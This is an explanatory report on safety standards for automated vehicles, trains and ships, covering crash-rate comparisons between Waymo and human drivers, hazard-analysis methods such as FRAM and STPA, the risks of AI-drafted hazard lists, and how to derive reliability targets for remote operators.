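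Other driver models include some anticipation of danger. The Fuzzy Safety Model, one of those compared in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, brakes early and comfortably to avoid braking hard later. A machine held to this standard must anticipate danger as well as react to it.

### A standard without numbers

A model of how someone brakes on a motorway is little use for judging how a driverless taxi should pass parked cars with children playing nearby. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The British government expected it to come into force in early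 2027.

The regulation's general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The UN also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation, the draft of which did not prescribe a single performance metric, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor their vehicles after deployment. This approach can cover far more situations than one driver model. It also gives manufacturers more say in what counts as careful driving, so the standard's strictness depends heavily on how critically the authorities review their safety cases.

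Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. Its section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to aim for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft of these principles in June 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027. The whole framework should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of government correspondence.

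The consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three standards that Britain's Law Commissions considered: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The government chose the first, which it considers stricter than the average because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Some respondents still found this standard too low for a machine. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and that going beyond the UN rules could delay the safety benefits.

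Examiners still need a usable definition of careful driving. The draft describes it in terms of behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British government expects that if vehicles behave like careful drivers in these respects, they will be as safe as careful drivers overall. Passing a driving test would not show this. By the 3/n rule, 100 hours without a serious error rule out only error rates above one per 33 hours. Examiners accept short tests for people because they can assume, for instance, that someone who recognises pedestrians in sunshine will also recognise them in light haze. The draft also leaves the handover from the car to a person inside it to other parts of the framework,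 so a car could meet this standard and still hand over too late for that person to respond.

### What train drivers can see

Railway engineers face the same problem with less evidence. Main-line drivers watch for people and objects on the track, and someone has to specify how well a machine should do this. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) reports more than 80 driverless metro lines in 48 cities, but the only driverless main-line operator it names is the mining company Rio Tinto in Australia.

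Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* ("Functional requirements for the sensors and logic of an automatic train operation unit"), measured how quickly train drivers notice objects near the track. They had 43 professional drivers operate two simulators, in Berlin and at the German Aerospace Center, and sound the horn when they saw a cube near the track. The cubes varied in size and contrast, and the trains ran at up to 160 km/h.

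Drivers took longer to react to cubes that were small or low in contrast, and size mattered at least twice as much as contrast. They also took longer when the train was slow, because an object ahead then grows more slowly in the driver's view. In Berlin, drivers typically needed 10.8 seconds to react to a small, high-contrast cube at 40 km/h, but 4.6 seconds at 160 km/h.

A designer who copied these reaction times into a specification could make a serious mistake, because the slower reaction leaves the train farther from the object. The cubes were visible from about 800 metres. At 40 km/h, the train covers 120 metres in 10.8 seconds, which leaves 680 metres. At 160 km/h, it covers 204 metres in 4.6 seconds, which leaves just under 600 metres. A useful requirement would therefore state the distance at which the machine has to detect an object.

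A machine that matched the driver would not always prevent a collision. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 990 metres to stop from 160 km/h, so a driver who sees the cube with 600 metres to go will still hit it. The driver can sound the horn and reduce the force of the impact, and a machine could meet the human standard by doing the same.

Milius and colleagues used their results to build a tool that predicts reaction times. For a high-contrast obstacle 50 centimetres wide and a train at 75 km/h, it predicts 11.4 seconds, in which the train travels about 240 metres. They recommend the tool mainly for demonstrations and advise against using it as a general basis for technical requirements. Drivers in the Berlin simulator took about 43% longer to react than those in the other simulator under comparable conditions, largely because of the screens, so a requirement based on one simulator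 would partly reflect the quality of its screen.

The drivers also knew that objects would appear, and they had no radio calls to answer. After seven hours on a real train they might react more slowly, although knowing the route would help them. The experiment recorded a detection time for every cube, so it does not provide the probability that a driver misses an object altogether, which an analyst would need for a fault tree.

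Besides seeing obstacles, a train driver can feel or hear that the train has hit something. A driverless train would need sensors for this even if it could see as well as any driver, and *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* deals with such sensors. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian lacked a reliable way to sense this kind of contact.

### Driverless taxis and human crash rates

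Crash rates measure performance across the whole job of driving. They also avoid the main problem with accident reports, which leave out the crashes that people prevent. Drivers lower the number of crashes per mile whenever they prevent a crash or stay away from danger, so a comparison of rates includes the effect of these actions even though nobody has identified them.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group.

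During those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that both crash equally often:

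| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| **With nonfatal injuries** | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| **Single vehicle** | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| **Side impact or angled** | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| **Runs into the car in front** | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| **Car behind runs into it** | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| **Involves a cyclist** | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

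The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for particular crash types are less certain, and the three crashes with cyclists are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a rate well over three times the human rate. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, based on two crashes, 3% higher in Austin.

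The method depends on judgement, and the companies wrote the descriptions being judged. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read similar descriptions and found that their wording could mislead it. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only seven. People may read more critically than the model, but they still rely on the companies' descriptions.

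Even so, misleading descriptions are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes instead of 64. To account for the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss nearly 140 crashes as too minor, almost half of the 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars that they dismissed.

Jang also avoided relying on the model's reading in a separate comparison, which covers every company that reports to the US road-safety agency. Among rear-end crashes that met a minimum severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Because the comparison uses no mileage data, it shows how the mix of crashes differs but not how often driverless cars crash.

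*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% compared with people driving newer cars, which often have driver assistance, so newer vehicles alone don't explain the difference.

Waymo itself has more recently reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026.

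These results are the strongest evidence against a general claim that people underestimate their own contribution to safety and expect too much of machines. On the streets where Waymo operated, its cars, with their remote assistants and maintenance staff, crashed much less often than human drivers, even though the human rate reflects everything drivers do to prevent crashes. An analyst who had assumed that a machine could not replace drivers' unrecorded skills would have been wrong about these streets. The results don't directly contradict the VDI committee, because its claim is about safety analyses and a crash rate is a measured outcome. A prediction in 2020 that removing the driver would remove 94% of crashes would still have been too optimistic, since the measured reduction was 68%.

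### Deaths, empty cars and other roads

None of the 64 crashes killed anyone, but this is weak evidence about the risk of death. At the rate in the same study, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about 1.1 times in 50 million miles. Driverless cars with the same rate would still have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Over 270 million miles, the expected number would rise to about six. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about one time in seven, so even half the expected number would not be convincing evidence that the fleet was safer. Waymo's 95% figure is based on more cases because it combines deaths with serious injuries. It is good evidence that severe crashes are rarer, and deaths have very likely fallen too, but it can't show by how much.

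Some crashes cause no injuries because nobody is in the car. In nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes, the car was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Sending an empty car to pick up a passenger has the benefit of putting fewer people at risk, but it doesn't mean the machine drives better.

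The safety comparison also depends on what kind of trip the machine replaces, because it drives some miles without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If the same was true of the 50 million miles, the cars had about 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger on board. For a person who would otherwise drive their own car, the reduction in crashes would then be 37% instead of 68%. For someone who would otherwise take a taxi, 68% may be the fairer figure, because taxi drivers also travel alone to their next passenger.

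The choice of roads matters too. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not calculate how much of the difference came from driving on slower streets. Their results also don't apply to freeways. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States after California's order over construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A regulator who required only a better average across all roads could have missed this problem, because millions of safe city miles would have outweighed it.

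### Better than average, or better than careful

All these comparisons use the average driver, while the UN and British rules call for a careful one. Nobody has recorded the crash rate of careful drivers separately, so Waymo's researchers built a model of a careful driver, called NIEON (not impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). The driver model in Regulation 157 has fixed reaction times, but NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly it becomes clear that another road user is doing something unexpected.

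In 2022, Waymo published a test of its model of an attentive driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The company simulated how the model, and then its own self-driving software, would respond to someone else's dangerous move. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and the software prevented 75%, so an attentive person would have achieved most of the software's benefit.

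This makes Waymo's advantage look much smaller against careful drivers than against average ones. If attention prevented the same share of ordinary crashes, careful drivers would crash about 0.38 times as often as average ones. Waymo's ratio was 0.32 (interval 0.25 to 0.40), so its cars might be slightly better than careful drivers or no better. The estimate is rough, because fatal crashes in one city may differ from ordinary crashes elsewhere. Careful drivers also cause fewer dangerous situations, which would lower their crash rate further.

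There is a good case for accepting a machine that only beats the average driver. If its crash rate is half the average, every trip it takes over from a typical driver makes the roads safer, and waiting until it beats careful drivers means more deaths. But it may replace drivers who are safer than it is. Someone who is always sober and attentive, with a crash rate 0.38 times the average, would raise their own risk by switching to a machine with a rate of 0.5. If mostly careful people switched, the roads would become more dangerous even though the machine is better than average. Britain's Act guards against this by requiring the government to aim both for vehicles as safe as careful drivers and for roads that are safer than they would be without those vehicles.

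## Methods that analyse human and technical contributions together

Crash rates reflect everything people do to avoid crashes, but a new machine's crash rate cannot be measured until it has driven millions of miles. Designers have to divide the work between people and machines long before then, so they need to analyse both on equal terms during design. Most established methods give them little help with this.

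### What the established methods leave out

In *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues (2022) reviewed methods for assessing the safety of more automated air traffic control, to see whether they help analysts find "automation surprises", in which a machine behaves in a way its operator doesn't expect. In a survey they cite, pilots experienced about three of these a year, without severe consequences.

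Of the 17 methods, 15, including fault trees, offered no explicit help with identifying surprises. An analyst can add a surprise to a fault tree as an event, but only after thinking of it. The two exceptions were human reliability analysis, which at least supplies categories of human error, and STPA, a newer method that models how people and software control a system.

Meyer and colleagues also think surprises fit badly into a fault tree, where an event either happens or doesn't, because an operator's picture of the situation can be anywhere from slightly to completely wrong. If the screen goes black in a control centre that monitors an airport by camera, the danger depends on how many aircraft are moving and how well the controller remembers where they are. The traffic itself depends partly on clearances the same controller gave earlier.

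The review is preliminary, and the team chose representative methods instead of searching for all of them. *Säkerhetsbedömning Ny Teknik 2030* ("Safety assessment of new technology 2030"), the final report of a Swedish project, reaches the same conclusion about automation surprises. Research on autonomous ships has a similar gap. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* notes that algorithms and sensors have advanced greatly, but researchers have rarely examined what people in the shore control centre will do and how they might fail.

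Such gaps could produce the bias that the VDI committee describes or the opposite one. An analyst who overlooks automation surprises overestimates the reliability of both the operator and the machine. Meyer and colleagues examined the methods but did not measure the error in analysts' estimates. To measure the bias directly, researchers would have to ask the same analysts to predict how often a crew and its automation fail, then compare both predictions with the actual failure rates. The Halden experiment did this for crews only and found no method that was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

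### FRAM: how small variations spread

Erik Hollnagel, who proposed Safety-II, also developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM first describes how a job normally succeeds, then looks for ordinary variations that could reinforce one another and cause a failure. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021), a study at the Technical University of Munich, uses FRAM to compare a human driver with an automated car.

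The analysis covers overtaking on a rural road because overtaking causes most collisions with oncoming vehicles there. In the scenario, a car follows a slower one at 80 km/h on a straight, dry road with a 100 km/h limit. Another car is behind it, and oncoming traffic approaches at 100 km/h. A person drives the overtaking car in one version and automation drives it in the other. People drive all the other cars in both versions.

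The first step in FRAM is to list the functions, which are the things that have to happen for the job to succeed, such as judging whether it is safe to overtake. Each function is described by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time. The output of one function can serve as any of the other five for another function. For instance, the driver's view of oncoming traffic is an input to the judgement about overtaking, and that judgement is a precondition for steering out.

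The team started with an existing task analysis of driving, then had ten people drive the scenario in a simulator, three times from each of the four cars' positions. On the third run from each position, they stopped the simulation five times to ask what the driver would do next. Seven human-factors experts reviewed the result, which contained 285 functions with 799 links between them.

**Step 2: estimate how much each function varies.** Someone can carry out a function too early, on time, too late or not at all, and do it precisely, acceptably or imprecisely. Grabbe and colleagues gave each possibility a score:

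| Timing | Score | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On time** | 1 | **Precise** | 1 |
| **Too early** | 2 | **Acceptable** | 3 |
| **Too late** | 4 | **Imprecise** | 5 |
| **Not at all** | 5 | | |

If a driver is on time (scored 1) in 90% of cases and too late (scored 4) in 10%, the timing score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the driver is precise (scored 1) in 20% of cases and acceptable (scored 3) in 80%, the precision score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. The function's variability is the product of the two scores, about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 25.

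In the third step, the team followed the variation through the links between functions. The next function can amplify a variation, pass it on unchanged or damp it, so they multiplied the timing and precision parts each by 2, 1 or 0.5 respectively. A variability of 3.4 could therefore grow to 13.5 or shrink to 0.8. They also gave more weight to functions with many links, especially links to other road users.

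The fourth step is to damp dangerous variations, keeping them within safe limits instead of eliminating them, since people need some freedom to adapt. In this study, the team did this by dividing functions between the driver and the machine.

### Who should overtake?

The comparison produced two quite different profiles:

| | Human driver | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Functions that pose the greatest risk** | 23 | 22 |
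| **What most of them involve** | Actions, such as steering and braking | Perceiving and judging |
| **Functions with high variability** | 5 | 25 |
| **Share of all functions that are critical** | 19% | 26% |
| **A function that stands out** | Keeping a distance from the car ahead | Observing oncoming traffic |

The links show why the last row matters. When a person keeps an uneven distance from the car ahead, nine of the twelve outgoing links lead to the driver behind, who can compensate by leaving more room. When the automation observes oncoming traffic badly, all eleven links lead to its own functions, and many of these feed into the judgement about whether to overtake, so nobody else can reduce the error.

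Overall, the automation had the higher variability. Grabbe and colleagues therefore advised against automating the whole manoeuvre until full automation is reliable. They recommended leaving the decision to overtake and the passing mainly to the driver. The automation would mainly handle following the car ahead, getting into position and returning to the lane. The driver and the automation would carry out 12% of the functions together.

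This conclusion depends heavily on how the scores were obtained. The team observed another 30 drivers in the simulator with eye-tracking equipment, but could measure the variability of only a few functions this way, mainly actions. For most of the others, including much of perceiving and judging, the team asked 30 people to estimate how often their own responses were late or imprecise in everyday driving. The results showed no major human risk in perception, but people are least able to rate themselves in this area, because a driver who never saw a motorcycle doesn't know they missed it.

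German accident data give some support for this suspicion. Overtaking in unclear traffic conditions accounts for 19% of deaths in overtaking accidents on rural roads, but the model didn't identify observing traffic or assessing the road as a major risk for human drivers. The model matches the data better on the leading cause, overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), because its human risks included judging the opportunity to overtake.

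Twelve experts, mostly from the German car industry, scored the automation, with six rating each function. Each expert chose the single most likely result instead of estimating percentages, which can distort the comparison in either direction. If a machine is late in 40% of cases, its timing score should be 2.2, but experts who all choose "on time" give it a 1. If it is late in 60% of cases, the score should be 2.8, but experts who all choose "too late" give it a 4. The ratings are also from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to today's software.

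Sharing the manoeuvre would also cause problems. A car passing at 100 km/h might have to gain 80 metres on the slower one, which takes about 14 seconds. If the driver handled following and passing and the automation handled the rest, control would switch between them three times, twice in the oncoming lane. Grabbe and colleagues prefer to divide individual functions instead, but they recognise that this could confuse untrained drivers. Their model uses the same functions for the person and the machine, so it leaves out the new work of coordinating the two.

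### STPA: who controls what

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding coordination problems. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the parts' combined behaviour within safe limits. The analyst treats both people and software as controllers, which give commands, receive feedback and act on their model of the situation.

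Imagine that the car in the Munich scenario proposes overtaking, the driver approves or cancels, and the software does the steering. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the accidents to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, the accident is a collision, and the dangerous condition is being in the oncoming lane with too little room.
2. Draw the control loops, with an arrow for each command and each piece of feedback between driver, software and car.
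3. For every command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Ask what could lead the controller to give that unsafe command, or keep the car from carrying out a safe one.

For the third step, the analyst works through a fixed list of possibilities. These are some examples for overtaking:

| Command | Driver | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing** | Doesn't cancel when an oncoming car appears | Doesn't steer back after the driver cancels |
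| **Given when it is unsafe** | Approves with an oncoming car 500 metres away | Steers out while another car is overtaking from behind |
| **At the wrong time** | Cancels when it is safer to finish passing | Steers back before it has cleared the slower car |
| **For the wrong duration** | Keeps braking in the oncoming lane | Stops accelerating halfway past |

An oncoming car 500 metres away is too close because the overtaking car and the oncoming car each cover about 400 metres in 14 seconds. The road has to be clear for at least 800 metres.

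In the fourth step, the analyst might find that the software can recognise cars only up to 300 metres away. Its designers know this and rely on the driver to check the rest of the road, but the driver assumes that the car wouldn't propose the manoeuvre if anything were coming. The sensor meets its specification, the software follows its rules, and the driver presses the correct button to approve, yet the car pulls out in front of another. A fault tree built only from broken parts would not include this accident. One remedy is for the display to show how far ahead the car has checked.

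The analyst can also use the diagram to find what a design would lose without a driver. If the analyst crosses out the driver, the command to cancel has no controller, and someone has to decide how the software will take over that job. This works only for commands that are in the diagram. An oncoming driver can also prevent a collision by braking or moving onto the verge, but the analyst will miss this contribution unless the diagram includes other drivers.

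Some designers of autonomous ships, who face the same difficulty with operators on shore, use STPA. Valdez Banda, Glomsrud and colleagues argue for using it early in design. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025) combine it with engineering models of the ship to map how operators and machines interact, because a lost connection, a human error or a faulty algorithm could disrupt their work.

### Concurrent task analysis: two task lists side by side

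Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the Norwegian university NTNU developed another method for systems that people supervise or control remotely. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* presents it for ships that may switch between supervision and remote control during a voyage. Such a switch changes the tasks of the operator and the ship, and earlier methods did not handle these changes well.

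The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram, a rough outline of how a scenario could develop, with events for everyone and everything involved. Concurrent task analysis then adds detail by listing the person's and the machine's tasks in parallel. Thieme (2020) calls it "success-oriented", since the analyst begins with what both have to do for the operation to succeed. According to UCLA's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, the analyst can then identify where failures start, which tasks connect the person and the machine, and how a failure in one affects the other.

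Applied to the overtaking car, the main tasks could look like this:

| Car | Driver |
|---|---|
| Detects the slower car and proposes overtaking | Notices the proposal |
| Waits for an answer | Checks the road and approves |
| Steers out and watches the oncoming lane | Watches the oncoming lane |
| Sounds an alarm if a car appears | Hears the alarm and cancels |
| Steers back | Checks that the car is returning |

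The alarm connects the two columns. If the car fails to detect oncoming traffic, the alarm doesn't sound, so the driver never begins the task of responding to it and has to notice the danger without its help.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the car misses one oncoming vehicle in 100. The driver fails to cancel after one alarm in 100, but misses half of all dangers when there is no alarm. An analyst who treated the car's detection and the driver's response as two independent safeguards would multiply 0.01 by 0.01 and expect one failure in 10,000. But the alarm does nothing by itself, so the driver can fail in either case:

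**0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.015**

That is about one failure in 67, or 150 times the first estimate. Setting out the tasks side by side shows the analyst how to combine the probabilities, but the analyst has to get the probabilities from elsewhere.

### Four methods in three mines

For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues at the University of Queensland and the University of Pittsburgh compared several methods in workshops with people who might use them. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The groups analysed self-driving haul trucks in a surface mine, an automated coal-cutting system underground, and a remotely operated coal-processing plant.

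Each group spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods. In a preliminary hazard analysis, or HAZID, participants discuss what could go wrong. In FMECA, they go through the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and rank the effects. The other two methods were STPA and SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience). SAfER examines how people make decisions.

SAfER is especially relevant to human contributions because it covers useful improvisation as well as errors. The analyst considers seven ways someone might deal with a situation, such as following the procedure, copying what others do, reasoning it through or putting it off, and asks whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate each one. In the overtaking example, a driver might simply follow the car ahead into the oncoming lane. The designers would want to prevent that, but might want to promote dropping back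 when the view is poor.

Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

| Method | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| **SAfER** | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| **STPA** | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| **HAZID** | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| **FMECA** | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The best and worst methods differ in effectiveness by only about a quarter of a point, which is too little to establish a winner with so few participants. There are also no post-workshop surveys from the haul-truck group. The planned order was the same each time, with STPA last, so participants were probably tired by then but had already spent hours discussing the hazards. SAfER received the highest rating, although no group completed a full SAfER analysis.

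Participants rated how effective the methods seemed, but the researchers did not plant known hazards in the scenarios and count how many each group found. The facilitators also noticed that all four methods produced similar information. The study is therefore better evidence of what practitioners will accept than of which method makes a mine safer.

The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. They found HAZID familiar and easy, but it relies on people who know what has gone wrong before, which is a serious weakness when the system is new. They had trouble applying FMECA to interactions between people and machines. The STPA diagram took time to draw, but it helped them agree on how the system worked.

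Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. They suggest starting with an STPA-style diagram, then using HAZID if the system already exists or an STPA-based version of FMECA if it is new, and adding parts of SAfER to examine people's decisions. They have not yet tested this combination.

### What these methods cost

A joint analysis can take a lot of work. In the Munich study, analysing one manoeuvre on a straight road in good weather involved up to 89 drivers and experts, plus the researchers. To cover curves, rain or darkness, the researchers would have to revise the model and estimate the variability again. Few companies could do this for every task, so it makes sense to use simpler methods first and save the detailed ones for tasks where the choice between a person and a machine is important and uncertain.

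The results also depend on the analyst. Two teams may draw different control loops or leave out different functions, as human reliability teams do when they break down a task. In the Munich study, the researchers chose how much weight to give links to other road users, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated these weights. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, note that FRAM in general lacks formal testing. In a talk to FRAM users, Grabbe (2023) went further and argued that such a model "can rather be calibrated than validated", partly because it has no single output to compare with a measurement.

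The researchers chose the numbers for "too late" and "imprecise" themselves, so variability scores are not probabilities. A score of 10 doesn't mean a function fails twice as often as one with a score of 5. STPA lists unsafe commands and their causes but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Analysts can't put either result directly into the formula for the chance of an accident.

Engineers can still combine these methods with a fault tree. They can use STPA or concurrent task analysis to identify which events the tree should contain and which failures depend on each other, then take the probabilities from human reliability analysis and test data. This makes them less likely to omit an important human or technical contribution, but the least reliable estimate still limits the accuracy of the final figure.

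### When AI drafts the analysis

Engineers can save much of the time these analyses take by letting a language model write the first draft. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that reading the draft could make them worse at finding what it leaves out. In Siddique's example of a robot that helps elderly people at home, an AI system might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss the ways someone with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that list may miss them too.

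Siddique describes four ways this could happen. The draft sets the categories the engineer thinks in. Checking its entries takes time away from looking for new hazards. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

The paper turns these ideas into a model. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of all hazards and the AI finds 65%. Siddique assumes that the four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find the remaining hazards to:

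**0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10**

The engineer then finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed, and the two together find:

**0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68**

The model gives these results for different ways of working:

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| **One engineer without AI** | 85% |
| **AI drafts, engineer reviews** | 68% |
| **AI handles only formatting and cross-references** | 84% |
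| **Three engineers and AI work separately, then combine their lists** | 88% |
| **Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps** | 90% |

Siddique calls the inputs illustrative, and none were measured from safety engineers at work. The largest effect, 0.3, comes from assuming that reviewers have 30% of their time left for independent thinking and therefore find 30% as many new hazards. The first hours of a search probably turn up more hazards than the last, so the loss could be much smaller. An engineer who kept about two-thirds of the normal ability to find new hazards would do as well with the draft as without it.

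The formulas have problems too. The 88% figure is for three engineers and the baseline is for one, so most of the gain could come from the extra people. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than that person finds alone, even though adding the AI's list to the engineer's cannot remove any hazards. Siddique also says that an AI drafter must find at least 74% of hazards to avoid making the result worse, but the paper's formula gives a minimum of 84%.

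Siddique cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that measured the quality of AI drafts. In these studies, 64% of a language model's responses about hazards contained something useful, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA analysis. AI has improved greatly since then, and the studies did not measure how the drafts affected the engineers who read them.

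The closest evidence about readers is a field experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond its abilities. This supports the idea that a plausible answer can mislead a professional, but the consultants were not looking for hazards, and the experiment did not separate Siddique's four effects.

If a better AI found 90% of hazards, the model would predict that 91% are found overall when the AI drafts the list and 92% when the engineer does, so the order would hardly matter. However, a company can't easily tell whether its AI has reached that level, because nobody has a complete list of a new system's hazards to check it against. Asking engineers to write their own list first is a precaution that takes little effort. It also lets the company compare what engineers find without the AI with what they find when they start from a draft.

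## Turning human reliability into design requirements

A safety analysis usually starts with an estimate of how reliable a person is, which analysts use to calculate the risk. Designers can also start with the risk they will accept, work out how often a person may fail, and design the job so that someone can stay within that limit.

### Working backwards from a target

Imagine a fleet of driverless vehicles with remote operators who help when a vehicle can't resolve a situation. All the figures here are illustrative:

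- The company accepts one harmful event in 10 million vehicle-hours.
- Each vehicle asks for help once in 100 hours.
- One request in 1,000 is safety-critical, and every critical request that the operator misses causes harm.

A critical request then comes once in 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 vehicle-hours, so:

**allowed failure probability = 100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01**

The company allows the operator to miss at most one critical request in 100. According to the ASEP values, people can achieve this in a complex but familiar task if they have enough time. When surprised and rushed, they fail in about 10% to 30% of cases, which would cause 10 to 30 times as much harm as the company accepts.

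Operators are unlikely to find critical requests familiar. An operator with 20 vehicles gets a request every five hours but a critical one only every 5,000 hours, or about once in three years of full-time work. Unless the designers do something about this, 0.3 is a more realistic error probability than 0.01.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on the other inputs. If one request in 100 is critical, rather than one in 1,000, the operator may miss only one critical request in 1,000. If instead only a tenth of missed critical requests cause harm, the operator may miss one in ten. The calculation also leaves out dangers that the vehicle doesn't recognise, because it sends no request about them. Any harm from these counts towards the same target, which leaves less room for operator error.

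### Dividing up the one in 100

The allowance of 0.01 has to cover everything that can go wrong between the request and the answer. A designer might divide it like this:

| What goes wrong | Allowance | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| **The connection or screen fails** | 0.001 | Backup equipment |
| **No operator is free** | 0.002 | Staffing |
| **The answer comes too late** | 0.002 | Warning time |
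| **The answer is wrong** | 0.005 | Displays and training |

On warning time, *Autonom und unfallfrei* (Dix, Helmert and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the remote supervisors that German law planned for driverless cars, cites experiments in which drivers took over from automation. The drivers needed five to eight seconds to perceive the situation but over 20 seconds to understand it, especially what other road users were doing. Suppose half of remote operators can understand a request, decide and answer within 30 seconds, and 95% within a minute. If their response times follow the same lopsided curve as in the reactor example, 99.8% of answers arrive within about 100 seconds.

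A car at 50 km/h travels almost 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds, so a remote operator who takes that long to respond can't prevent an imminent collision. The vehicle has to do that itself, and it has to stay safe for 100 seconds after asking for help. In traffic, that usually means it has already stopped somewhere suitable.

Displays have a large effect on the chance of a wrong answer. Boring (2022), in *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels*, illustrates this by applying the multipliers from SPAR-H to a base rate of one error in 1,000. A moderately complex task doubles the error rate and a highly complex one multiplies it by five. A poor display multiplies it by ten, and a missing or misleading one by 50. When a highly complex task is combined with a missing or misleading display, the operator makes an error one time in four. Boring stresses that these figures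 are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a poor display alone raises the error rate to one in 100, twice the allowance for wrong answers.

A good display has to replace what a driver would see and feel in the car. Even drivers in the car misjudge the speed of oncoming cars. In one experiment that Dix and colleagues cite, their estimates ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. In another, people sitting on a chair beside a car gave distance estimates up to 29% different from those of people sitting in it. The screen should therefore show measured speeds and distances. It should also show the camera images, because an operator who sees only the software's interpretation can't notice when the software has overlooked something.

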